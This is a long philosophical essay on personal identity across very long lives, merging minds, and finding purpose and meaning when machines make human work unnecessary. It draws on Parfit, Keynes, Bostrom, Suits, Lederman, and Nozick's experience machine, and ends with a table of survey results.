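The other half of Williams's dilemma is harder to escape. Pereira and Timmerman illustrate it with a case from Jeff McMahan, in which a woman of twenty has an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years of happy life but radically change her personality. She would hate the sports she now plays, lose touch with her closest friends, and make plans that seem bizarre to her today. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. If they are right, people want more from survival than a long and happy future in the same body.

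But the treatment works quickly, while a long life would change her slowly. Sophie-Grace Chappell thinks this matters because a person's projects overlap "like the threads in a rope" rather than all ending at once, so at thirty she has reason to care about herself at a thousand. Marya Schechtman replies that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly.

Derek Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) helps explain why both of them sound right. It discusses an imaginary operation in which surgeons divide his brain and put each half in a new body. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. He can't be both of them, since they are two people, and there is no good reason to say he is one rather than the other. But if only one half had been transplanted successfully, most of us would say that he had survived. Having two such successors can hardly be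 as bad as having none. So he can have what matters in survival even if no later person is him.

In *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, Parfit (1976) identified what matters as psychological continuity and connectedness. Direct links connect people to their earlier selves, as when they remember an experience or carry out an old intention. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links. Connectedness comes in degrees, unlike identity, which is all or nothing.

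Suppose that each year a woman keeps 99% of what remains of her original memories, intentions and character traits. After a century she has 37% of them, and after a thousand years about four in every 100,000. Real people don't forget so evenly, and some childhood memories outlast those of last month. But as long as the losses continue, a person can stay closely connected to who she was the year before and still end up with almost nothing in common with who she was at the start.

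Philosophers disagree about whether a chain of psychological connections is enough to make you the same person. According to *Is connectedess necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), the standard psychological theory allows a future person to be you even if no direct connection remains. David Lewis thought that direct connection was necessary, so a body that outlived its connections would later house a different person. His example was Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Book of Genesis. Lewis was prepared to count him as a different person after about a century and a half.

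On Lewis's view, the original person is gone well before Vinge's tape loop begins, even if she hasn't grown at all. On the standard view, she may never be gone if the change is gradual. Parfit's approach is more helpful than either because it doesn't require a date on which she stops existing. If she wants to be alive next year and medicine keeps her alive, she gets nearly everything she wants, and the same will be true of the person she has become in a million years. But if she wants now to still be there in a million years, she may get very little of what she wants. People rarely had to separate these two wishes while the longest lives lasted about a century.

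Such a life might still be worth having. David Benatar points out that Williams's reasoning would also give small children no reason to grow up. Pereira and Timmerman write that one of them wanted as a child to be a professional footballer, and would have found it deeply weird to hear that he was going to be a philosopher. He still had good reason to grow up. This is a strong objection to the idea that a future is worthless to us if we can't identify with the person living it. It is less comforting for adults, because someone of forty may have spent decades building a way of life that she would hate to lose, while a child of five has hardly settled on one.

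The kind of change matters as well as the amount. Parfit imagined a generous young Russian nobleman who fears that he will grow greedy with age. Knowing that the change will be gradual would not comfort him. He would presumably feel differently about becoming wiser or learning ten languages. Vinge's immortal is supposed to keep everything it was and add to it, which sounds more like learning languages than growing greedy. But additions can crowd out what was there. A first love that took up a quarter of someone's life at twenty takes up a very small part of it at a million years old, even if she remembers every day of it.

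In his 1998 reply to Hanson, Vinge himself described a way of growing that might leave more of the person intact. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might not be much deeper than a human's. The parts that work outside awareness would grow instead, so the creature would seem rather like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Such a mind might feel plenty of kinship with the human it used to be. If this is possible, growth doesn't have to estrange people from their past, and it no longer follows that they would be wishing for a successor.

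The roboticist Hans Moravec was even less worried about this kind of change. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after Vinge's death, includes an interview in which Vinge recalled meeting Moravec at a conference in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because anyone taking part would find the change smooth. "I intend to ride that curve", he said. He may well have been right that every stage would make sense to whoever was living through it. But the change was also smooth for the young woman with the 99% memory, and she ended up with hardly any of what she started with.

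### Minds that copy and merge

All of this assumes that each mind has a single line of descent, but Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves. In 1971, Parfit had already imagined people who unite every autumn and divide every spring. After enough years, a chain of memories would link nearly everyone to nearly everyone else. We would then have to rely on direct connections, rather than continuity, to tell people apart.

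Vinge wondered whether the bandwidth of a connection, the rate at which it carries information, might help distinguish self from others. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that speech carries about 39 bits per second. Roughly 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. If each carries ten bits per second, Zheng and Meister's figure for a typical cortical neuron, together they carry two billion bits per second, about 50 million times as much as speech. Vinge's suggestion would fit how we count two hemispheres as one person and a married couple as two. Hardly any connections today have a bandwidth between these two. If technology filled that gap, it would be a matter of degree whether two sisters with a fast enough link were one person or two.

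A faster link between brains and computers might not do much for brains like ours. Elon Musk founded Neuralink to build one because he thinks fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about ten bits per second, which a telephone could already handle. If they are right, merging will require minds with a different design, not just a faster link. Vinge was already imagining such minds, and a mind that ran as a program could presumably copy itself without surgery.

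Everyday ethics almost always assumes that people are separate. A promise binds the person who made it, punishment is supposed to fall on the person who committed the crime, and giving is generous only when somebody else receives the gift. Suppose a woman borrows money and makes a copy of herself, and the copy then merges with a stranger who has never been in debt. Who owes the money? Courts might be able to decide, since they already work out who inherits the debts of companies that divide or merge. The case would be harder if she had committed a murder, because the merged mind, unlike a company, might suffer in prison, and half of it would be innocent.

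Vinge himself used companies as a model in his most hopeful essay on the subject. He prepared it for a British science-fiction convention in 1996 and later attached it to his replies to Hanson's contributors. He thought evolution frightens people because they picture animals, which have a strong sense of the boundary between themselves and others and succeed at one another's expense. Bacteria instead exchange genes across an immense range of types, so the losers in one contest often contribute to the solution of the next. He compared them to a library of solutions going back four billion years. When oxygen poisoned the air almost two billion years ago, it drove some bacteria from the planet's open surface, but they survived elsewhere and their abilities remained in the library.

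Companies also compete mainly through knowledge. Few people die when one fails, and its staff take what they learned to their next job. Unlike bacteria, companies can grow enormously and shrink again. Vinge imagined billions of linked minds that combined both patterns. Very large minds would form to work on a hard problem, then break up into smaller ones, some perhaps no bigger than a human mind, when the work required moving around. Minds that lost a competition would still take part. He admitted that this would still be frightening, since it undermines the idea of a lasting self, but he didn't think it had to be cruel.

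The comparison is reassuring about the survival of knowledge, but much less so about that of whoever has it. Bacterial genes last for billions of years, but bacteria die in enormous numbers, and a course of antibiotics may kill nearly all of them except one resistant strain. Employees still have their own lives after their company closes, but a mind that had dissolved into a larger one would have no separate life to return to. Some people might not object. A mathematician who cares only that somebody proves the theorem would lose little by merging with the mind that proves it. But a woman who wants to meet her great-great-grandchildren wants to be there herself, and it wouldn't be the same if a larger mind with her memories met them instead.

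## Purpose when no human effort is needed

People who live much longer will have many more days to fill, but Keynes expected filling time to become a problem long before anyone stopped ageing. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that people in the more advanced countries would live four to eight times as well within a century. That takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which require positional goods such as the longest yacht. He thought growth would soon meet the absolute needs, though the relative ones may have no limit.

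Keynes thought evolution had shaped human impulses for the struggle to subsist, so winning it would deprive mankind of its traditional purpose. People would then face their "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom to live "wisely and agreeably and well". Wealth had already relieved many well-to-do wives in England and America of cooking, cleaning and mending, and they could find nothing more amusing to do. He feared that everyone else would follow them into a kind of nervous breakdown. He quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing nothing for ever, while others sang psalms in heaven. He thought such a life would be tolerable only for those who did the singing, and that few people could sing.

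Keynes's fifteen-hour week is famous as a forecast of leisure, but he also meant it to keep people from having too much leisure. He expected most people to need some work to be contented, so he wanted to spread the remaining work as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts. He also expected them to welcome small tasks at home.

Keynes wasn't sure that striving was worth preserving. He wrote that the "purposive" man doesn't love his cat but his cat's kittens, and not really the kittens but their kittens. Someone who always works for a later result never enjoys the present one, and might be better off without the habit.

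The molecular biologist Gunther Stent thought people would lose their sense of purpose. In his 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age*, he argued that progress brings about its own end. People who grow up in insecurity acquire a strong drive to master the world, and their successes make it safer. Each generation then grows up with more security and less of this drive, until too few people have it for progress to continue. Stent also thought the arts and sciences were nearly finished, because chemistry and biology had a limited amount left to discover and physics was becoming too expensive.

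Stent expected a golden age to follow, free from toil and ambition, like his idea of Polynesia. This was an odd model, since Polynesians had settled islands across the Pacific by canoe. John Miles's review *Passages about Earth* quotes more of the forecast, in which a minority would keep the machines running. The others, mostly unemployed, would live for sensual pleasure, and some would barely distinguish what was real from what they imagined.

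Keynes feared that people would still want to strive when they had nothing left to strive for. Stent expected that desire to fade too, so the people of his golden age wouldn't miss striving. In his account, the people who suffer are those who live through the change and outside observers who hold the old values.

Delbrück thought the book bold and important, but Dickerson was unconvinced. He pointed out that farming, which began around 9000 BC, had also freed people from a full-time struggle to eat. He imagined a scholar of hunting who complains that the new herdsmen pen up their prey and have lost the will to hunt. A few early farmers may have spent their spare time idly, but the surplus also fed craftsmen, and eventually led to cities and writing. This is a good objection to Stent, because it shows that security needn't end ambition. But early farmers still had plenty to do that only people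 could do, so their history doesn't show what happens when machines do the new things too.

### Beyond the loss of jobs

Keynes left people two sources of purpose, small duties at home and the needs of others. He noted that it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for other people after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself. Bostrom's deep redundancy would remove both sources, because machines would do the housework and help the neighbours better than any person could.

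Even in private life, people do many things for the result. They go to the gym largely to be fit. Hammerton's review of Bostrom mentions tiny robots that would condition the body during sleep, and EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work*, an interview with Bostrom, raises the question of whether anyone would still go to the gym if a pill worked better. Either technology would give people an athlete's fitness without exercise.

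Less exotic technology could make shopping unnecessary. An algorithm would only have to predict a customer's tastes more accurately than she can. If she still goes to the shops for a lamp, she will come home with one she likes less than the one the algorithm would have sent.

Learning takes longer to replace, but if brain editing could give someone fluent Portuguese on request, it would also remove the need to study anything else. People could still learn anatomy from a textbook, but that would be a needlessly slow way to learn it.

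A jogger or student who ignores a technological shortcut wastes only her own time, but a parent who ignores one may be wasting a child's chances. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes Bostrom's artificial nanny as flawed in all the right ways, so the child would still experience coping with an imperfect adult. Bostrom calls raising a child without such a nanny "D.I.Y. parenting". In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a 2025 guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman finds it hard to say whether Bostrom is right. Much of the work of care meets small needs, and Lederman suggests that the value people get from helping each other might outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better. A child may also want her own father to read her a story, even if he reads it badly. As long as she wants that, he gives her something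 the nanny can't, but a child who has had the perfect nanny since birth may never come to want it.

Friends could become redundant in the same way. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, has a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but some of her other friends already prefer the AI. Greenberg would mind if his companions weren't conscious. Bostrom replied that people might stop thinking about whether their companions are conscious, and that some artificial ones might be.

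People could still run, browse or study for pleasure, but that pleasure may depend more on being useful than they realise. A man who enjoys cooking for his family might enjoy it less if they would all have preferred a dinner made by a machine.

### How far Bostrom's replies go

Bostrom accepts that redundancy would take away a great deal and looks for what would remain. The Independent reports that he offers "five rings of defence" against futility. Alexander's *Book Review* arranges Bostrom's suggestions by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating.

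The least strict views of a good life require only pleasure, which technology could supply in almost any amount. Bostrom calls the point trite but says that pleasure might turn out to be the most important thing, and he suspects that people who look down on it would change their minds after trying it. Abundant pleasure would address the fear that a life without work would be dull or miserable, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that a person can feel wonderful and still live badly. Bostrom's example of such a life is a junkie on a flea-infested mattress, with nothing going on except the pleasure.

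So he suggests that people could take pleasure in beauty, in understanding the truth or in admiring what is good, much as some religious traditions imagine heaven. Alexander notes that plenty of scholars already devote themselves to great books that other people wrote, and nobody thinks their lives are meaningless. In utopia, people could appreciate literature as well as the critic Harold Bloom did, or far better, and could also contemplate a finished science. This pleasure is no longer empty, because it has an object, but it is still passive, because people have nothing to do and can't fail.

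Bostrom then discusses artificial purpose, a goal that people set themselves in order to have something to strive for. A golfer wants to get a ball into 18 holes and accepts that she must use a club, though she could carry the ball round by hand. Climbers likewise forgo the helicopter that could take them up a mountain. People in utopia could set goals in the same way, but they would have to rule out many more shortcuts.

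The philosopher Bernard Suits had based a utopia on this idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Its hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, which sings all summer while the ants work. Lederman quotes Suits's definition of games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Work aims to remove obstacles, so if it succeeded completely, there would be no work left to do. Suits concluded that only games would then have a point, so they must be part of the ideal life that all the work was for.

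John Danaher defends a version of this utopia in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He doesn't regret the loss of jobs, because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time. In his view, games could still give people skills to master, company and chances to act well, even if nothing outside the game depended on who won. The definition of a game also covers Robert Falcon Scott's journey to the South Pole, which nobody needed him to make and which ended in his death on the way back. Lederman therefore prefers the term "artificial projects", because "games" sounds trivial.

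Games address the complaint about passivity and bring back the chance of failure, but they don't satisfy people who want their efforts to matter outside the game. Suits saw this difficulty himself. His Grasshopper imagines utopians who build houses that nobody needs and work on problems that computers solved long ago. When they realise that they are only playing, they decide that their lives are hardly worth living and begin to pretend that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones.

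Bostrom thinks other people can supply more solid reasons. Suppose Anna wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants her to climb a mountain by her own efforts. A machine can't do this for her, because Ben's wish is about what she does. In Greenberg's more everyday example, a couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding may be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote the speech, even if it was very good.

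Alexander finds the pure form of this gimmicky, particularly if Ben has pledged to be sad unless Anna climbs. He thinks a World Cup player whose community cares about the result is in a more natural version of the same position. Anna's reason to climb is also weaker in a world where people can edit their desires, because Ben could avoid the disappointment himself by deleting his wish. Most affection is different. A father who wants his daughter at his birthday party didn't adopt the wish to keep her busy, and he would be hurt if she suggested he have it removed.

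Bostrom offers tradition and ritual to people who reject any purpose that somebody created for their benefit. Robots can't fast on a Jewish family's behalf on Yom Kippur, for example. Alexander's secular example is a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which only they can do. Bostrom expects such reasons to seem more important once the urgent ones have gone. He compares them to stars, which are there all day but hidden by the brightness of the sun.

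A duty to the dead is real, not invented to pass the time, but it does little to satisfy someone who wants to make a large and original difference to the living. Alexander doubts that anyone could make such a difference in utopia. He adds that most people don't make one now and are "just sort of getting by", which they could keep doing in constant bliss.

### Whether a useless life can have meaning

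The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards what is good in a way that produces value. As Hammerton explains, Bostrom accepts that deep redundancy rules this out, because human effort adds nothing if a machine would have done everything better. But a person could still be virtuous, and could love and appreciate the good things around her. Utopia would give her better opportunities for this than the present world does, and Bostrom asks why that shouldn't be enough for a meaningful life. He also proposes his own theory, that meaning comes from a purpose that takes up much of a person's life and reaches beyond it. Producing value is one way to have such a purpose, but he thinks loving the good can be another.

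Ordinary judgements partly support each side. A man who deeply admires kindness but walks past a drowning child hasn't led a better life by admiring it. Appreciation looks like a poor substitute for action in his case, but only because the child needed help. A woman who can no longer move and spends her last years loving her family and listening to Bach neglects nobody, and few people would call those years meaningless. Utopians would be more like her than like him. Even so, a nurse who has saved a hundred lives seems to have something that neither the woman nor the utopians have, and Metz's theory explains what it is.

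Bostrom suggests that even if utopia has less meaning, far more pleasure and beauty might make up for the loss. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh one kind of good against another, and that without such an explanation no one can tell whether they would.

In an example with invented numbers, a good life today scores 10 for pleasure and 10 for meaning, while a life in utopia scores 1,000 for pleasure and 0 for meaning. If the two scores are added, utopia scores higher, by 1,000 to 20. If they are multiplied, because pleasure is worth little in a life without meaning, utopia scores lower, by 0 to 100. But if loving the good supplies even 2 points of meaning, utopia scores higher on either method, by 1,002 to 20 or by 2,000 to 100. Bostrom's dispute with Metz therefore matters most to people who think that some meaning is indispensable. Bostrom may only have to show that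 appreciation supplies some meaning, even if it supplies less than achievement does.

Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks how closely work is tied to meaning and value in human life. Part of the argument is that people have traditionally realised themselves through work. Marx held a strong form of this view in his 1844 notebooks. According to Lederman, Marx thought that people recognise themselves in one another by producing what others need, and that they become fully human only through this recognition. If that is right, deep redundancy would end this recognition, and no game could replace it. But work's traditional role doesn't show that nothing else could fill it, since until now nearly everyone has had to work.

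Peter McCluskey mentions in his *Book Review* of Bostrom that children and retired people live without jobs and nobody considers them failures. Their leisure might have been as hard to imagine in 1800 as a whole society's leisure is now. One reader of Lederman's essay, who had been retired for over four years, said he was happy going to films and playing video games without looking for meaning. These cases count against the idea that everybody needs a job. They are weaker evidence about deep redundancy, because children are still growing up and many retired people look after grandchildren who need them.

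McCluskey also thinks Bostrom passes too quickly over Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose. Robin Hanson goes further in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, arguing that Bostrom has asked how people like himself would live in utopia and has little to offer those who want honour, conquest or countless descendants. Hanson doesn't expect whoever lives in the far future to share Bostrom's values, so the problem of purpose could look quite different to them. But that doesn't much help anyone who has to decide now whether to aim for such a world.

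### Sport, religion and real danger

Alexander doubts that even Bostrom's last defences against purposelessness would work. A weightlifter's results depend on biology and training, and the sport is exciting partly because nobody fully understands either. If scientists did, a computer could read a lifter's genes, prescribe the perfect regimen and predict exactly how much he would lift in a year. A few people with the best genes would compete to follow the regimen most faithfully, and one of them could lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. Team games would still involve some luck, but if players could redesign their bodies, the richest might buy the best ones, and most of the contest would be about what the rules allowed.

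Accurate prediction of results would harm watching sport more than playing it. Most people who enter a marathon know that they won't win, and many can guess their time to within a few minutes, but they still have to run the distance. They would, however, lose the hope of surprising themselves, which for some runners is a large part of the attraction.

Religion has a similar problem. If much greater intelligence showed that no religion is true, Bostrom's ritual would lose its point for believers. If it showed that a particular one is true, Alexander thinks that going to church might feel like doing one's taxes. He also asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs, or atone if they could have their sinfulness removed. Practices based on loyalty would probably outlast those based on faith. Many families celebrate Christmas or Passover without believing, and they would be unlikely to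 stop if the religion were proved false.

The zones where utopia is suspended are the only part of the book that Alexander liked without reservation, but his example of a climber dying in a crevasse shows how hard they would be to run. If rescuers always came, the danger the climber wanted would not be real. He could agree on a safe word beforehand, but then he would climb knowing that one word could save him. If there were no safe word, other people would have to let him die when they could rescue him without risk or loss to themselves. One argument for leaving him is that he chose the rule calmly and wanted it to be final. But he chose it before he knew what it was like to be dying in a crevasse. Many mountaineers today carry emergency beacons and still feel that they have climbed the mountain, so perhaps few people would need a zone that ruled out rescue.

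Alexander wonders whether utopia could also have its own Amish, who would live in a zone closed to modern machines, do heavy farm work, and go hungry if the corn failed. In one respect this would go beyond any game, because people would need a farmer's work for as long as he stayed. A golfer can stop whenever she likes, but a farmer in the zone can't end his hunger by deciding to stop. The need would be artificial, since it would exist only because somebody kept the machines out, but the hunger would be real. The hardest question is about the farmers' children, who never chose the zone and might die there of illnesses that doctors outside could cure.

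Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2002) depicts a utopia without such zones. A computer that must not let humans come to harm gains control over physical reality. It cures everyone, grants nearly any wish and lets nobody die permanently. Caroline, who was old and dying of cancer, gets her youth back. Centuries later she is famous for a sport in which people suffer elaborate, violent deaths. The computer agrees not to intervene until she is dead, but then it always restores her. She has taken artificial purpose as far as it can go, and it isn't enough, because she gets back anything she loses. In the end she and the computer's maker persuade it to undo the change, and they wake on an empty Earth.

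The novel vividly shows what Bostrom's games might lack for someone like Caroline, but it is much less persuasive as a case against utopia. She is one woman with an unusual temperament, and she ends a world that many others may have enjoyed, without asking them. A zone where death was permanent might have given her what she wanted while letting them keep their world.

### Grief for the end of discovery

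About once a week since the release of ChatGPT, Lederman had frozen with dread at the thought that everyone would lose their jobs. He wrote his essay to work out whether anything of value would really be lost. He had grown up believing that making discoveries was one way to live a good life. But discoveries are limited, because nobody can be the first to find what has already been found. If machines made all the remaining ones, no human could live a life of discovery.

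Lederman came to think that being first isn't what matters. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, since he still relieved all that suffering on Earth. This seems right about being first, but the example doesn't quite fit the case that frightens Lederman. Fleming couldn't have looked up the alien's answer, so people still needed his work. A scientist in a post-instrumental world could look up everything, and would lose the chance to be useful as well as the chance to be first.

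Lederman thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself, unlike being first, and that we would lose something real if no one needed our help. But he denies that this loss would outweigh the gains. He argues that most work is worse than professors tend to remember, and he finds something narcissistic in regretting the end of disease because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. He thinks love, friendship and new works of art could more than make up for the loss. He also thinks people would still have one job, which is to make themselves into particular people with their own patience, humour and taste.

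The dread didn't go away, and Lederman decided it was closer to grief. He compares it to what has happened in Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. The local dialects have separate words for chestnuts at every stage of preparation, and names for each short stretch of the path to the summer pastures. Young people now drive up too fast to name the places, and no longer speak the dialect. The old people mourn this loss, but they don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal. People can reasonably grieve for something even when its loss is, on balance, for the better.

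This explains how Keynes's dread could be reasonable even if the age of leisure turned out well. It also fits McCluskey's suspicion that some critics of utopia belong to an elite that knows how to succeed under present conditions. Lederman says much the same of himself, and describes professional Americans as "workists", who identify themselves by their degrees and jobs as others do by their mountains and trees.

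One part of his grief is harder to explain by his upbringing. He isn't a star in his field, but he understands enough of what humanity is doing to feel part of a joint effort. He fears that the work of a superintelligence would be as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach. Bostrom could reply that people might enhance their minds until they understood it. They could then follow the work without contributing to it, though they might have to change a great deal first.

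Lederman expects the next generation to be fine, because they will have grown up knowing how to live in such a world. Stent's golden age also depended on new generations replacing old ones, each wanting to strive a little less than its parents. But if the technology that ends work also ends ageing, the people who grew up needing work will not die out. They might miss work for thousands of years, unless they could learn to want something else or have the desire for work removed.

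## Choosing what to want when minds can be edited

In a world that is merely rich, a widower still grieves and a bored heir still has to find something to do. In the plastic utopia, where human nature is, in Bostrom's words, "fully malleable", any complaint could also be remedied by changing the person who has it. A technician could switch off grief, boredom or the wish for a purpose, and removing that wish might well be easier than providing a purpose.

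Editing people's desires to fit their circumstances is a suspiciously good answer to dissatisfaction. A landlord who made his tenants fond of damp would end their complaints without repairing the house. But changing the person isn't always a cheat. If a man is terrified of spiders in a country with no dangerous ones, a therapist who removes the fear helps him. People therefore need a way to judge which of their desires to satisfy and which to remove.

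### Why the choice goes round in a circle

In his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, for things like a cigarette or a walk, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants this craving not to govern what he does. Mind editing seems good for him, since a technician could delete the craving and leave him with the will he wanted.

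However, the technician could just as easily delete his wish to be free of the drug, which would make him what Frankfurt called a willing addict. Either edit ends the conflict. To choose between them, the addict has to ask which of the two desires he would rather keep, and his answer would express a third-order desire, which the technician could also change. The general problem runs:

1. To choose between sets of desires, a person needs a standard for ranking them.
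2. Her standard is itself something she wants or values, so she could edit it too.
3. She therefore has to decide whether to keep it, and she needs a standard for that.
4. If she uses the same one, she will usually find that it passes. If she uses another, she has to decide whether to keep that one.

Frankfurt saw that a person could have desires about her desires, desires about those, and so on without end. He thought she could stop this series by identifying decisively with one of her desires, and he later explained this partly as being satisfied with it, meaning she had no inclination to change. Satisfaction is a sensible stopping point for people today, but less so in a plastic utopia, where a technician could make anyone satisfied with any desire.

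In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. One of her examples is the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, and they tell you that no human can understand what it is like, but they now judge by a vampire's tastes. Becoming a parent is a more ordinary example. You can't know beforehand what it will be like for you, and if you decide based on the preferences you will have afterwards, you have to explain why they should count already.

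*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2010) is an imaginary letter from one of the reader's possible future selves, who describes how good life is in utopia so that the reader will choose it. The letter may be honest, but its writer judges that life by a utopian's standards, not the reader's current ones.

The circle does little harm when a person's standards before and after the edit agree. Someone with severe depression usually wants it to lift, and is glad afterwards that it did. A cautious rule would therefore allow only edits that a person approves of both before and after. But a series of small approved edits could still turn someone into a person they would originally have hated to become, as could the gradual changes of a very long life. Paul suggests choosing instead by whether you want to discover what the new life and its new preferences would be like. This makes good sense of becoming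 a parent, but helps less when a clinic can also adjust how curious people are.

People have always been in this circle, since nobody chooses the standards they start with. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. We revise our values in a similar way. A man may decide to work less because he loves his children, without asking whether he should love them. This works tolerably well because most of our values stay the same for years. In a plastic utopia he could change all his values in an afternoon, so he would first have to decide which ones to keep.

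### A woman who misses struggle

Suppose Ines spent thirty years fighting to keep a small theatre open. In utopia the theatre never lacks money, and she misses the fight. She could move to one of the zones where utopia is suspended and run a theatre that will close if she fails. She could enter a simulation, perhaps like the one Alexander imagines, in which a utopian spends a century as Napoleon, beginning with his birth in Corsica, and remembers little or nothing of life outside. She could have a technician give her the feeling of having struggled and won. Or she could have her wish for struggle removed.

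What she should do depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain count. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether they want them or not.

| | Real struggle | Simulated struggle | Feeling of having struggled | Removal of the wish |
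|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | Only if she would enjoy it most | Better, if it is more fun | Good, and quick | Good, if she is happier afterwards |
| Desire theorist | Best, since it is what she wants | Only if a simulation is what she wants | No, since she would only believe she had struggled | Disputed |
| Objective-list theorist | Good, if she achieves something worthwhile | Partly good, since the effort and skill are real | Bad, since it rests on a false belief | Acceptable, if other goods fill the gap |

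The hedonist has the least trouble with the circularity, because he can rank lives by how pleasant they are without asking what anyone wants. But if plain bliss feels better, he has no reason to prefer any version of the theatre.

Desire theorists have the most trouble. Removing Ines's wish ends her frustration but gives her nothing she wanted. If that is as good as satisfying her, the easiest way to a perfect life is to want almost nothing. If only satisfied desires count, and more of them are better, she should acquire plenty of easy ones. Parfit tested this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an imaginary drug that gives no pleasure and does no harm. An addict wakes every morning with a very strong desire for the drug and has a free supply for life. If we add up her satisfied desires, addiction improves her life, though hardly anyone would agree to become addicted. Parfit suggested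 counting only people's preferences about their lives as a whole, which explains why they would refuse. But a technician could also change those preferences so that the addict preferred a life of injections.

Editable minds are a problem even for objective-list theorists, who seem to avoid circularity because their final standard isn't a desire. People still have to work out what belongs on the list by consulting convictions that a technician could alter. Someone who had lost all concern for truth, for example, would be unlikely to notice that it was missing.

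Whichever theory is right, Ines has a practical reason to try the zone before having the wish removed. If she hates the zone, she can come back and have the wish removed next year, but if she removes the wish first, she may never have any reason to ask for it back.

### Bliss without tawdriness

Editing someone's mind to give them the feeling of having struggled is a form of wireheading, which means producing pleasure or satisfaction by acting directly on the brain. The name comes from experiments with electrodes. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains, and in later tests some rats did so thousands of times an hour. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has since argued that such electrodes may produce mainly wanting, with little pleasure, in which case the rats pressed the lever more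 from compulsion than enjoyment.

Bostrom thinks people recoil from wireheading because they know only poor versions of it, such as drugs. In the good version that Alexander's *Book Review* describes, you might walk through the woods at sunrise feeling a blend of a parent's joy at their first child's birth, Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity, and the ecstasy of St Teresa. In the afternoon you could have a different blend. If this seemed meaningless, a technician could add a sense of meaning, since people often describe drug trips or mystical visions as the most meaningful experiences of their lives.

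This is a good answer to the charge of tawdriness, because such a walk doesn't resemble a rat pressing a lever or a junkie lying on a mattress. But a father's joy at a birth is about his daughter, and if he has the same feeling while looking at a birch tree, the feeling no longer fits its object. Bostrom could reply that sunrises deserve more joy than most people can feel, so a technician who increased that joy would be correcting a fault. That seems right about sunrises, but it wouldn't justify a man's feeling Einstein's excitement when he had understood nothing. Alexander thinks the remaining fear is that utopians will feel happy and full of meaning, but that their feelings will be "objectively wrong and contemptible".

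### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is the usual test of whether feelings have to be about something real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the version he published in 1989. In it, a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, for the rest of your life. Once inside, you won't remember entering. Other people can have machines too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick expected most people to refuse to enter.

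*The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) sets out the argument that hedonism is false because it implies that plugging into the machine would be best for you, when it would not be. Nozick also rejected the desire theorist's explanation, that the machine is bad for people only because they want reality. He thought that contact with reality matters "whether or not we desire it". This disagreement matters in a plastic utopia, where people can edit their desires. If Nozick was right, a man who had his desire for reality removed and then plugged in would lose as much as anyone else, but would not mind. If the desire theorist is right, removing the desire would make plugging in harmless.

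Bramble sides with Nozick and thinks that even people who would gladly plug into the experience machine seem to be making a mistake. This may be true, but most people who judge them mistaken want to live in reality themselves.

Several philosophers have since put the choice to larger groups. Felipe De Brigard reversed it in an experiment described by The Chronicle of Higher Education. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and being offered the chance to unplug. He told some nothing about their real lives, others that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

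*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tested responses to Nozick's original scenario and to one about a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences, and must now choose between life inside it and life outside. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Cosker-Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) asked Americans on an online survey platform about a machine for one person only. A second group also had to suppose that all their family and friends had gone into machines of their own.

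| Scenario | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | 79 students | 84% |
| Already in a machine, real life not described | 24 students | 54% |
| Already in a machine, real life in prison | 24 students | 13% |
| Already in a machine, real life rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, with far more pleasure in the machine | About 80 students | About 45% |
| Boris, with equal pleasure either way | 81 people online | 90% |
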